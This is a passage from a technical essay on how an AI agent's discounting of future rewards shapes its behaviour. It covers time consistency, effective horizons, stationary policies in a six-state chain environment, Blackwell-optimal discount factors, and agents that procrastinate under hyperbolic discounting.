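Suppose all the weights are positive and the weights at age k are not a multiple of the weights at age 1. Then there are two remaining steps, t₁ and t₂, for which the ratio of their weights differs between the two ages. If r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent prefers the early reward at one age and the late reward at the other, so the discount is not time-consistent.

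With the hyperbolic weights from the table, let k = 10, t₁ = 10 and t₂ = 11. At age 1 the rewards are 9 and 10 steps away, with weights 1/10 and 1/11 and a ratio of 0.91. At age 10 they are 0 and 1 steps away, with weights 1 and 1/2 and a ratio of 0.50. Let r = 0.70, which is about halfway between the two ratios. At age 1 the early reward is worth 0.070 and the late one 0.091, so the agent plans to wait. At age 10 they are worth 0.70 and 0.50, so it takes the early one.

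If a step has positive weight at one age and zero weight at the other, the agent can be given a choice between a reward of 1 at that step and no reward at all. Only the path to the reward is optimal at the age where the step has positive weight, but both paths are optimal at the other age, so the sets of optimal policies differ. If the weights rise over time, r may exceed 1, in which case dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes.

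The 2011 version proves the converse by making the agent indifferent between the two paths. If r equals the ratio at age 1, both paths are optimal at that age. If the agent is consistent, both must also be optimal at age k, so the ratio must be the same at that age.

### Why only geometric discounting has both properties

If a discount is sliding, the reward at step t + 1 has the same weight at age 2 as the reward at step t had at age 1, because the delay is the same:

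d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t).

If it is also time-consistent, the theorem gives

d(2, t + 1) = α₂ · d(1, t + 1).

Together these give d(1, t + 1) = d(1, t)/α₂. Each weight is the previous one multiplied by the constant g = 1/α₂, so the discount is geometric. Conversely, the geometric weights g^(t−k) meet both conditions, because they depend only on delay and equal the age-1 weights g^(t−1) multiplied by g^(1−k). Constant weights (g = 1) also meet both conditions, but they amount to no discounting.

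Lamont and colleagues write geometric weights as gᵗ, counting t from the agent's first step. At age k, these weights equal g^(t−k) multiplied by gᵏ. This factor is the same for every reward, so it doesn't change the agent's choices.

Economists describe the same result in terms of time consistency and two other properties of preferences, invariance and stationarity. Invariance means that the agent ranks delayed rewards the same way at every age, which corresponds to a sliding discount. Stationarity means that pushing two rewards back by the same delay doesn't change which is better. *Time consistency and stationarity* discusses Halevy's (2015) result that invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, and it argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own. On that view, an agent that wants to keep to its plans has no special reason to discount geometrically, since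 it can give up invariance instead.

### Weights attached to dates

Many discounts are time-consistent without being invariant. Any list of weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on is time-consistent if the agent uses the same list at every age, and every time-consistent discount has this form, apart from irrelevant scaling. The value formula for AIXI and AIμ uses a single sequence γₜ, so it covers exactly the time-consistent discounts. An inconsistent discount needs the second index of the discount matrix.

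Power discounting, with weights t^(−β), is of this kind. With β = 2, the agent at age 10 gives the next step (10/11)² = 0.83 times the weight of the current one. At age 100 the factor is (100/101)² = 0.98. The agent has become more patient, but its plans stay consistent because it already used the factor 0.98 at age 10 to compare steps 100 and 101.

Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if they are attached to dates. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use the weights 1/(1 + κt), where t counts from the start of the task and not from the present. After s steps, the weight of a reward a further n steps away is

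1/(1 + κ(s + n)) = 1/(1 + κs) · 1/(1 + κ′n), with κ′ = κ/(1 + κs).

The first factor is the same for all rewards. The second is an ordinary hyperbolic discount of the delay n, with a smaller κ′ in place of κ. If κ = 1 at the start, then κ′ = 0.1 after nine steps. So an agent can discount hyperbolically at every age and still keep to its plans, as long as κ falls with age at this rate. The usual hyperbolic discount is inconsistent because it starts again with the original κ at every step.

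The shape of the weights still affects which plan the agent makes. In one example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid chooses between a nearby target with an average reward of 20, weighted as step 1, and a further one with an average reward of 35, weighted as step 3. With geometric weights and g = 0.8, the targets are worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 and 0.512 × 35 = 17.9, so the agent goes to the further one. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, they are worth 20/2 = 10 and 35/4 = 8.75, so it goes to the nearer one. It then keeps to its choice under either discount. On Atari games, an agent that kept its hyperbolic weights attached to dates, and so needed a policy that depends on the time as well as the state, did better than an earlier method that ignored the dependence on time.

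The next table compares five common discounts. The fixed-lifetime discount counts every reward equally up to a known last step m. The moving-horizon discount counts H rewards equally, starting with the current one, and ignores the rest, just as a chess program that searches to a fixed depth ignores later moves.

| Discount | Weight d(k, t) | Sliding | Consistent | Finite sum | Effective horizon at age k |
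|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | g^(t−k), with 0 < g < 1 | yes | yes | yes | ln 2 / ln(1/g), at every age |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k))^β | yes | no | only if β > 1 | same at every age if β > 1, undefined if β = 1 |
| Power | t^(−β), with β > 1 | no | yes | yes | about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) · k |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | no | yes | yes | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Moving horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | yes | no | yes | H/2 |

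The fixed lifetime and the moving horizon at the bottom look alike, but only the moving horizon changes a reward's weight as the agent ages. With H = 2, the reward at step 3 has weight 0 at age 1 and weight 1 at age 2, and multiplying by a positive factor cannot turn 0 into 1. But to use a fixed lifetime, the designer has to know m in advance.

### The effective horizon

The last column of the table follows the definition in Hutter's 2006 article. The effective horizon at age k is the smallest number of steps h after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. If Γₖ is the sum of all weights from step k on, this means that

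Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½ · Γₖ.

Under geometric discounting, the share of the total weight left after h steps is gʰ, so half is left when h = ln 2 / ln(1/g). With g = 0.95, this gives h = 0.693/0.0513 = 13.5. After 13 steps 51.3% of the weight is left, and after 14 steps 48.8% is left. Hutter remarks that an agent with this factor won't plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

For power weights with β = 2, the sum Γₖ is close to 1/k, so about half of the weight remaining at step k is left at step 2k. At age 10 the remaining weights add up to 0.105, and from step 20 on they add up to 0.051, so the effective horizon is 10 steps. At age 100 it is 100 steps. A smaller exponent makes the agent more farsighted. The horizon is about three times the agent's age with β = 1.5 and about 0.4 times its age with β = 3.

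Hutter finds this growth attractive because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. He suggests that people are similar, since someone aged k years rarely plans more than k years ahead. The horizon can also grow faster than the agent's age. With the weights 1/(t · ln² t), it is roughly k² steps at age k, or about 10,000 steps at age 100.

The half-weight threshold is a convention. Leike defines the horizon for any remaining share ε, and the choice of ε affects the horizon much more under power discounts than under geometric ones. The comparison below uses the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which behave like t^(−2) but have the exact sum Γₖ = 1/k.

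| Share of weight left | Geometric, g = 0.95, any age | 1/(t(t + 1)), age 10 | 1/(t(t + 1)), age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| 1/10 | 45 steps | 90 steps | 900 steps |
| 1/100 | 90 steps | 990 steps | 9,900 steps |

At age 10, the geometric discounter looks further ahead by the first measure and much less far by the other two. A single number therefore describes a geometric discount well but gives little information about the distant tail of a power discount. The tail matters when a planner has to stop looking ahead at some point, and Kim and Lee use the effective horizon to choose that point. Their agent predicts rewards only up to the horizon for a chosen ε, which changes the normalised sum of discounted rewards by at most ε.

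A fixed horizon also limits what an agent can take into account over a long life. Hutter considers a sequence that pays 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for three, 0 for four, and so on. The average reward approaches 1/2, but under geometric discounting the value of the future swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. With g = 0.95, an agent at the start of a run of 100 zeros gives all the rewards after the run only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the weight. Under the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the horizon grows with the agent's age and covers more and more runs, so the value approaches 1/2.

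### Discounts with an infinite sum

Hyperbolic discounting with β = 1 has no effective horizon, because its weights don't have a finite sum. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows slowly but without limit, reaching 2.9 after ten terms, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million. Any steady positive reward would therefore have infinite value, as it does without discounting.

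Raising β slightly above 1 makes the sum finite. Lattimore and Hutter recommend this because the discount keeps similar properties if β is close to 1. The horizon can still be very long. With κ = 1, the horizon is one step for β = 2 but about 580 steps for β = 1.1.

The alternative is to keep β = 1 and restrict the rewards. Lattimore and Hutter allow discounts with infinite sums as long as the expected value of all rewards after step t shrinks to zero as t grows, whatever policy the agent follows. This condition allows an environment that stops giving rewards after a known date but excludes one that gives a steady reward forever. They note that Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount altogether, so that the preference for early rewards comes from the environment. This is elegant, but the designer can no longer directly control how farsighted the agent is.

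A cut-off also works. Moghimi and colleagues assume a known last step for their main method. For tasks without an end, they follow the chosen discount up to a planning horizon and then switch to a geometric discount. Lamont and colleagues used β = 1 with a tree search that looked 10 steps ahead, so the agent added up only a few weights. Such a cut-off moves with the agent, which makes the agent's discount partly a moving-horizon discount. The same search depth would make even a geometric discount slightly inconsistent.

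### Nearly consistent discounts

Rounding errors can also disturb a consistent discount, so it matters how much harm a small inconsistency can do. Lattimore and Hutter answer this with a continuity theorem. Suppose that at each age the agent takes the action that is best by its current weights, assuming that it will keep to its plan. Its regret is the value of the plan it made at age 1 minus the value of what it actually does, with both values measured by the age-1 weights. The distance between the weights at neighbouring ages is

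Δ(k, k + 1) = Σ over t ≥ k + 1 of | d(k, t) − d(k + 1, t) |.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(T − 1, T).

Here ε is any tolerance, and T is the first step from which the agent at age 1 values all remaining rewards at no more than ε, whatever policy it follows.

The proof replaces one discount vector at a time. Measuring the gap in value between the first plan and the actual behaviour with the age-2 weights instead of the age-1 weights changes the gap by at most Δ(1, 2), because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the age-2 weights, the first plan can't be better than the plan the agent makes at age 2, so the age-2 plan can replace it in the bound. The same step is repeated from age 2 to age 3, and so on. Each step adds one distance to the bound, and what happens from step T on changes the value under the age-1 weights by at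 most ε.

The theorem's bound depends on how the weights are scaled, even though scaling doesn't affect the agent's choices. If the geometric weights are g^(t−k), the distance between neighbouring ages is 1 for any g, and the bound is useless. If they are gᵗ, the distance is 0, and the theorem correctly gives no regret. One should therefore rescale each vector to match the first as closely as possible before applying the theorem.

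Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent with a consistent discount that can only look N steps ahead. After each step, the agent can consider one more reward, and the distance between the two vectors is the weight of that reward. The bound is then the sum of the weights from step N + 1 to step 2N. (The paper prints slightly different limits for this sum, but the conclusion is the same.) With the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, looking 10 steps ahead gives a bound of 2.27, when the largest possible value is 6.51. Looking 50 steps ahead gives a bound of 0.05, when the largest possible value is 9.95. The inconsistency therefore soon becomes negligible as the agent looks further ahead.

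This works because the rewards that come into view have small weights. With a moving horizon of H steps, each reward that comes into view has full weight. The bound is then H, which is also the largest possible value, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the agent can put off a reward forever.

In general, this bound cannot be improved much. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment and a discount for which the distances add up to slightly more than T − 2 and the regret is slightly less than T − 2. But the theorem describes the worst case, and the actual regret depends on the environment. In the choice between two arms, for example, the informed agent has no regret under any discount with positive weights, however inconsistent, because the same arm is always better.

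## When a fixed discount gives one action per state

Lamont and colleagues reason that, because the informed agent knows the true environment, its policy "for a fixed discount" will stay the same in any given state, provided that the environment is Markovian. A short list with one action per state would then describe everything the agent does under a given discount, and we could compare two discounts by comparing their lists. Their claim is correct for geometric discounting, but it needs more premises than they state, and it fails for power discounting, one of the three kinds they tested.

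### The claim as a proposition

A policy is stationary if the agent takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, whatever its age. The informed agent's policy is stationary if all of these premises hold:

1. The environment is an MDP whose rules never change, so the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state and reward.
2. The agent knows these rules from the start.
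3. The agent observes the current state.
4. The discount is sliding, and every plan has a finite value.
5. The planner finds a plan with the highest value.
6. When several actions are equally good, the agent picks one by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first on a list.

To prove this, compare the agent at two ages at which it is in the same state s. A plan here is a rule for all future actions, which may depend on what the agent observes from now on. If w(n) is the weight of a reward n steps away, the value of a plan is

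w(0) · E(reward now) + w(1) · E(reward in one step) + w(2) · E(reward in two steps) + …

The first three premises imply that each expected reward depends only on the state s and the plan, not on the agent's age. The fourth implies that the weights don't depend on its age either. So every plan has the same value at both ages, and the same first actions are best. The planner finds these actions, and the fixed rule picks the same one each time.

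Multiplying all the weights at one age by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, so the proof also covers geometric weights written as gᵗ. It also covers a planner that always looks ten steps ahead, because its cut-off moves with the agent.

"Fixed discount" can also mean weights attached to dates, which is how Kim and Lee define a general discount. The fourth premise usually fails under this reading. Geometric discounting is fixed in both senses, which may be why the claim looks obvious.

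The proof compares the agent with itself at another age, but doesn't compare the agent's plans with what it later does. At every step the agent makes a new plan and takes only the plan's first action. Lattimore and Hutter call the resulting behaviour the mixed policy. They avoid calling it optimal because an agent with an inconsistent discount may not complete any of its plans.

### The chain environment

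Lamont and colleagues designed a small deterministic MDP to separate short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones. It has six states, S0 to S5, and two actions. One action takes the agent to S0, or keeps it there, and gives a reward of 4. The other action moves the agent to the next state and gives no reward, except in S5, where it gives a reward of 1,000 and returns the agent to S0.

An agent that starts in S0 therefore needs six advances to earn 1,000. It could earn 24 in the same time by taking the small reward at every step. Without discounting, advancing is better because it averages about 167 per step instead of 4. But five unrewarded steps come before the large reward, so an agent that is impatient enough prefers the small one.

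Lamont and colleagues don't calculate how impatient a geometric agent has to be, but the answer follows from the rewards. Suppose the agent needs m more advances to reach the large reward. It can advance m times, or it can take the small reward m times. Either way it ends up in S0 after m steps, so only the rewards on the way differ. Advancing is worth 1,000 · gᵐ⁻¹, because the large reward comes m − 1 steps from now. The small rewards are worth 4(1 + g + … + gᵐ⁻¹). Dividing both by 4, advancing is better if

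250 · gᵐ⁻¹ > 1 + g + g² + … + gᵐ⁻¹.

Advancing part of the way and then turning back is never worthwhile, because the agent gives up small rewards and gets nothing for them.

| State | Advances needed | Advancing is best if g is above |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 6 | 0.363 |
| S1 | 5 | 0.272 |
| S2 | 4 | 0.169 |
| S3 | 3 | 0.065 |
| S4 | 2 | 0.004 |
| S5 | 1 | any value |

At g = 0.3, for instance, the large reward is worth 2.43 from S0 and six small ones are worth 5.71, so the agent stays in S0. At g = 0.4, the large reward is worth 10.24 and the six small ones 6.64, so the agent advances. Lamont and colleagues observed the switch at a somewhat higher g, between 0.4 and 0.6.

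The thresholds fall along the chain because the large reward gets closer. An agent with g = 0.2 would never set out from S0, but if someone placed it in S2, it would go on to the end, collect 1,000, return to S0 and take the small reward from then on. Its policy is still stationary, because its behaviour changes only when its state does.

### Removing the premises one at a time

A fixed discount may not give one action per state if the environment's rules change with time. Suppose the large reward is available only until step 100. With g = 0.9, an agent in S0 at step 95 can still collect it by advancing at steps 95 to 100, so it does. At step 96 it is too late, so an agent in S0 takes the small reward. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the general case, where both the rules and the discount factor can vary with time.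 An optimal policy still exists that picks a single action for each pair of state and time.

Including the time in the state would restore the premise, but then no state would occur twice, just as with complete histories. We could therefore infer nothing about the agent's behaviour from the proposition.

**Known rules.** In the choice between two arms, the environment has only one state. A learner that tries the unknown arm, gets nothing and goes back to the safe arm therefore takes different actions in the same state, because its best action changed when its beliefs did.

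Suppose the agent in the chain sees only a blank screen but knows that it starts in S2. It can track its position by counting its moves. With g = 0.2, it advances four times, collects the large reward, and then takes the small reward forever. Its policy is still a function of the true state, which it works out from its history, but an experimenter who listed the agent's actions for each observation would find two for the blank screen.

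**A sliding discount.** Power discounting with β = 4 gives the reward at step t the weight 1/t⁴, so the fourth premise fails while the others can all hold. Suppose the agent begins in S0 at age 1. If it sets out at age k and keeps advancing, it receives 1,000 at steps k + 5, k + 11, k + 17 and so on, with a value of

1,000 · ( 1/(k + 5)⁴ + 1/(k + 11)⁴ + 1/(k + 17)⁴ + … ).

This sum is 0.8351 for k = 1, 0.4642 for k = 2, 0.2808 for k = 3 and 0.1812 for k = 4. If the agent takes the small reward first, it gets 4/k⁴ plus the best value available from the next step on.

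| Age in S0 | Set out now | Take the small reward first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8351 | 4.0000 + 0.5308 = 4.5308 | small reward |
| 2 | 0.4642 | 0.2500 + 0.2808 = 0.5308 | small reward |
| 3 | 0.2808 | 0.0494 + 0.1812 = 0.2306 | set out |

The agent takes the small reward at ages 1 and 2 and sets out at age 3. From then on it always advances, because at later ages the gain from setting out at once is even larger relative to the weight of the small reward. The agent's state, knowledge and exponent β are the same at ages 2 and 3, but its action is different.

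At age 3, this agent gives the next step (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32 times the weight of the current one. A geometric agent with g = 0.32 would stay in S0. The power agent leaves S0 because its factor rises with each later step, to 0.41 and then 0.48, so no single discount factor describes how it weighs future rewards, even at one age.

With a fixed lifetime, the agent can take different actions in the same state at different times. Suppose it counts every reward equally up to step 20 and ignores the rest. In S0 at step 15, it has just enough time to finish the chain, so it starts. At step 16 it no longer has enough time, so it takes the small reward. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) considers a discount factor that changes with time. Many standard results for a constant factor then fail, including the result that the agent's preferences between policies stay the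 same over time.

**Exact planning.** An approximate planner may make different errors on different visits to a state, especially when two actions have nearly equal values. Approximation can also be a reason to prefer a policy that changes with time. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer and Lesner (2012) analysed standard methods that improve a plan in repeated rounds, with an error of up to ε in each round. The resulting stationary policy may fall short of the best value by up to 2gε/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor, and they argue that no better guarantee is possible for these methods. Modifying the methods to produce policies that vary with time lowered this limit to as little as 2gε/(1 − g). At g = 0.9, the two limits are 180ε and 18ε. Some stationary policy is still optimal in these problems, but a planner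 that makes errors may not find it.

**A fixed rule for ties.** A geometric agent in S0 whose discount factor is exactly at the threshold values its two actions equally. If it chooses between them at random on each visit, its action will vary, but it loses no value.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that with an inconsistent discount, the value of the mixed policy may depend on how the agent breaks ties between equally good actions. The difference can be very large, as the chain shows when the agent has a moving horizon of seven steps, counting the next seven rewards equally and ignoring all others. In S0, taking the small reward and then completing the chain gives 4 + 1,000 = 1,004, and so does completing the chain first and then taking the small reward. An agent with a stationary policy that breaks this tie in favour of advancing earns 1,000 every six steps, while one with a stationary policy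 that favours the small reward faces the same tie again at the next step and earns 4 per step forever.

### Stationary policies and kept plans

The second of these agents has a stationary policy but never follows its plan to complete the chain after one more small reward. The power-discounting agent's policy isn't stationary, but at age 1 its best plan was to take two small rewards and then advance forever. It followed that plan because its discount is time-consistent.

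An agent that serves two people can show either behaviour, depending on how it combines their preferences. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, studied groups whose members discount geometrically with different factors. Suppose an agent in the chain has two owners, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.4, who both benefit from every reward. The agent starts in S0 and maximises the average of the two owners' values.

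| Plan from S0 | Owner with 0.1 | Owner with 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance forever | 0.01 | 10.28 | 5.15 |
| One small reward, then advance forever | 4.00 | 8.11 | 6.06 |
| Two small rewards, then advance forever | 4.40 | 7.25 | 5.82 |
| Small rewards forever | 4.44 | 6.67 | 5.56 |

The best plan is to take one small reward and then set out. If the agent gives both owners equal weight again at the next step, the table is unchanged, so it takes another small reward, still planning to set out afterwards, and this repeats forever. The combined discount is sliding, so the policy is stationary, but the agent never carries out its plan. It produces an average value of 5.56 instead of the 6.06 it planned for.

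Millner and Heal prove that the group's preferences are time-consistent only if, at each step, each member's weight is multiplied by that member's discount factor and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the patient owner's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 after one step. Setting out is then worth 8.23 and taking another small reward first is worth 7.29, so the agent sets out as planned. It therefore takes different actions in S0 at ages 1 and 2. As long as both owners keep some influence and their discount factors differ, the agent's preferences can't be both time-consistent and independent of its age.

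Which of the two properties is better depends on what the agent is for. Millner and Heal argue that age-independent preferences are often a poor choice for group decisions, because the group reverses its plans even though none of its members would reverse their own. Moghimi and colleagues criticise the use of a stationary policy with hyperbolic discounting on similar grounds, since the policy may not be optimal for any objective that stays fixed over the whole task.

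Economists use "stationarity" for a different property. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measured it in an experiment with students. In the main version, the students first said how much money in a week would be worth as much to them as $100 today, and then how much in five weeks would be worth as much as $100 in four. Four weeks later, they answered the first question again. (Some questions used $10 instead of $100.) The first two answers are equal if the student's preferences are stationary, the first and third if they are time-invariant, and the second and third if they are time-consistent.

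A stationary policy in an MDP corresponds to time invariance, because the agent must treat the same trade-off the same way at different ages. The distinction between time invariance and stationary preferences matters for people as well as for idealised agents. Halevy found that more than half of the students were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their inconsistency came from a change in preferences between the two dates.

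### How the best policy depends on the discount factor

With two actions in each of six states, the chain has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic stationary policies. Only six are ever optimal for a geometric agent. The most impatient agent advances only in S5. Each time g increases past a threshold in the table, the agent advances in one more state, and above 0.363 it advances in all six.

Similarly, in every MDP with finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). The last interval extends to 1, so once the discount factor is high enough, raising it further doesn't change what the agent does.

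The result for discount factors near 1 goes back to David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), which considers a system that someone observes at regular times and influences by choosing an action. Maximising income is substantially harder without discounting, and Blackwell approached that problem by letting the discount factor tend to 1. A policy is now called Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy also has the highest possible long-run average reward.

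*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. For a fixed stationary policy, the state values satisfy a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain g, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in g. In the chain, for example, advancing forever from S0 is worth 1,000g⁵/(1 − g⁶), and staying there forever is worth 4/(1 − g).

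The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials. A nonzero polynomial has only finitely many zeros, so the ranking of two policies can change only finitely often as g increases. There are also only finitely many policies and states to compare, so above some value of g the ranking stays fixed. A policy that is optimal just above that value remains optimal up to 1.

The chain is unusually simple because a more patient agent always advances in at least as many states. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once between three actions. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6g − 8g², which exceeds 1 only when g is between 1/4 and 1/2. A very impatient agent therefore chooses the first action, a moderately patient one chooses the second to gain the 6, and a more patient one returns to the first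 because it gives more weight to the later loss. They prove that the choice between two policies can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen discount factors, if the environment has enough states.

The third action gives rewards of 0, 8/3 and then −16/9. Its value is 1 at g = 3/4, where it ties with the first action, and lower at every other g. An agent with g = 3/4 may therefore choose the third action, even though the first is optimal for all g from 1/2 upwards. To account for such ties, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest g above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 3/4 in their example and 0.363 in the chain.

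In other environments the Blackwell discount factor can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example. In the start state, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or make an attempt for a reward of -1. If the attempt succeeds at every stage, the agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it fails at any stage, the agent returns to the start. With eleven states and a probability of 1/2 at each of the ten stages, an attempt succeeds once in 1,024 times. The agent should try only if the endless reward is worth at least about 1,000, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.999. With 31 states, the discount factor has to be within about a billionth of 1.

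The same authors also give a value that is always high enough. If an MDP has n states, whole-number rewards of at most W in size, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, every discount factor above 1/(1 + ρ) is sufficient, where

ρ = 1 / ( 4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C ).

Here C is the number of ways to choose (n + 1)/2 objects, rounded down, from n + 1. For the chain, n = 6, M = 1 and C = 35, and dividing the rewards by 4 gives W = 250. Then ρ = 1/35,000, which guarantees the final policy for g above 0.99997. The true threshold is 0.363. The guarantee is very cautious here because it has to cover every environment of the same size, including those in which a reward only just outweighs a long series of losses.

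Whether a discount factor such as 0.99 is far-sighted depends on the environment. It is far above what the chain requires, but an agent with g = 0.99 would never make an attempt in the eleven-state example.

### Inferring the discount from the policy

If an interval of discount factors leads to the same policy, an observer can't recover the exact factor from the policy alone. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, developed a method for finding all the factors that fit the policy. They assume the observer knows the environment and its rewards, and sees what the agent would do in every state.

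The method uses a result that Smallwood published in 1966: as g increases, the optimal policy can be traced through changes in one state at a time. At each end of an interval, therefore, the observed policy ties with a policy that differs from it in one state. In the chain, an agent that advances only in S4 and S5 has six of these neighbouring policies. At g = 0.004 its policy ties with the one that returns from S4, and at g = 0.065 it ties with the one that also advances from S3, so the agent's discount factor lies between these values.

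In general, the method solves one polynomial equation for each neighbour, keeps the solutions at which the observed policy is optimal, and tests the policy again at a point between each pair of solutions. The tests between solutions are needed because a policy may be optimal on several separate intervals. In the example with three actions, an agent that chooses the first could have any discount factor of at most 1/4 or at least 1/2.

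The range can become much wider if the agent is only approximately optimal. In a four-state example from Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, one policy is optimal only for discount factors above 0.91, but its value is within 10% of the best from 0.09 upwards. An observer who allowed for errors of that size could rule out only discount factors below 0.09. The chain is more informative because the value of the large reward rises steeply with g. In S0, the values of the two actions are within 10% of each other only when g is between about 0.354 and 0.371.

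A more serious difficulty in the chain is that the observer may not see the whole policy. An agent that starts in S0 with any discount factor below 0.363 stays there, so its actions in the other five states never appear. Agents with g = 0.05 and g = 0.35 would behave identically, although their policies differ in three states. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues leave partly observed policies to future work. An experimenter who controls the environment can observe the whole policy by placing the agent in each state in turn.

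Changing the rewards also helps. If the large reward in the chain is R, a geometric agent sets out from S0 when

R/4 > (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵)/g⁵.

The threshold is exactly 0.5 for R = 252, about 0.8 for R = 45 and about 0.9 for R = 32. If an agent sets out for 45 but not for 32, its discount factor must be between about 0.8 and 0.9. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested this way of narrowing down the discount factor with simulated agents in environments of 10 to 100 states, changing the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages. The true factor was always 0.9. In two of the four simulations, both ends of the remaining range rounded to 0.90. In the other two, the range was 0.87 to 0.90 and 0.87 to 0.91.

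All of this assumes that the agent discounts geometrically. The proposition allows a partial check: an agent that meets the other five premises but takes different actions in the same state can't have a sliding discount. The power-discounting agent would fail this check at age 3. The agent with two equally weighted owners would pass, because it takes the small reward at every step, as a geometric agent with g = 0.3 does, and only its plans would show the difference.

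## Changing plans without learning anything new

The informed agent can predict everything that happens in a deterministic environment, so if it abandons a plan, the cause must be its discount. Strotz showed that plans can change "even absent new information", in the words of *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). The chain environment is small enough to check this by hand.

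### Starting tomorrow, every day

Suppose the informed agent is in S0 and discounts hyperbolically with β = 2 and κ = 1.8, so it gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + 1.8n)². The agent adds up ten rewards, starting with the current one. The weights are 1 for the current reward, 0.128 for the reward one step away, 0.0100 for five steps away, 0.0072 for six and 0.0054 for seven.

If the agent sets out at once, the large reward is five steps away and is worth 1,000 × 0.0100 = 10.00. The remaining four steps are too few for a second trip, so the agent collects small rewards instead, which add 0.08. The other plans are valued the same way.

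| Plan from S0 | Small rewards before the trip | Large reward | Small rewards after the trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out now | 0 | 10.00 | 0.08 | 10.08 |
| One small reward, then set out | 4.00 | 7.18 | 0.05 | 11.23 |
| Two small rewards, then set out | 4.51 | 5.41 | 0.03 | 9.95 |
| Small rewards throughout | 4.98 | 0 | 0 | 4.98 |

The best plan is to take one small reward and then set out. The agent takes the reward and remains in S0. At the next step it counts every delay from the new present, so the table is unchanged and it takes another small reward. At every step it plans to set out after one more reward, so it never does, and it earns 4 per step forever. Lamont and colleagues reported an unchanging plan of this kind at κ = 1.8 and describe their agent as "eternally procrastinating".

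This happens because, on any day, the agent prefers to wait exactly one more step. Waiting from today until tomorrow gains a small reward worth 4 and lowers the value of the large reward by only about 2.8. Valued from today, waiting from tomorrow until the day after gains a small reward worth only 0.51 and lowers the value of the large reward by about 1.8.

A geometric agent with g = 0.398 also values the large reward at 10 from S0. But for this agent, one more step of delay would reduce that value to 3.98. It would lose about 6 to gain 4, so it sets out at once.

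The hyperbolic agent would procrastinate even without the ten-step limit. If it counted all future trips, it would lose about 3.4 by waiting a step and gain 4. With β = 2 and ten steps, the agent procrastinates at every κ above about 1.47, and it never plans to give up the large reward, however high κ is. A very high κ makes all later rewards nearly worthless compared with the current one, but hardly changes how they compare with each other.

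This agent has a stationary policy, like the agent with two equally weighted owners. It differs from a very impatient agent with geometric discounting only in its plans.

### A reward that improves with waiting

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent never receives any reward. At each step the agent can move right and receive nothing, or move up and receive a single reward, after which there are no more. The reward for moving up is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on.

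An agent with a moving horizon of two steps ignores everything after the next reward. At step 1 it can have a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it moves right, planning to move up afterwards. At step 2 the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, and it moves right again. The next reward is always slightly larger than the current one, so the agent moves right forever and earns zero.

A longer moving horizon doesn't help, because the agent always plans to move up at the last step within its horizon. An agent with a one-step horizon does better than all of these. Waiting gains it nothing within that horizon, so it moves up at once and collects 1/2.

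A geometric agent eventually stops waiting, because the rewards improve by less and less while each step of delay reduces their value by the same proportion. With g = 0.9, moving up at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583 as seen from step 1, so the agent plans to move up at step 3. When step 3 arrives, it compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting another step, and moves up as planned.

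Lattimore and Hutter call the first agent's behaviour the worst that inconsistency can cause. They think game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely suffer from it because few strategic games have rewards arranged like this.

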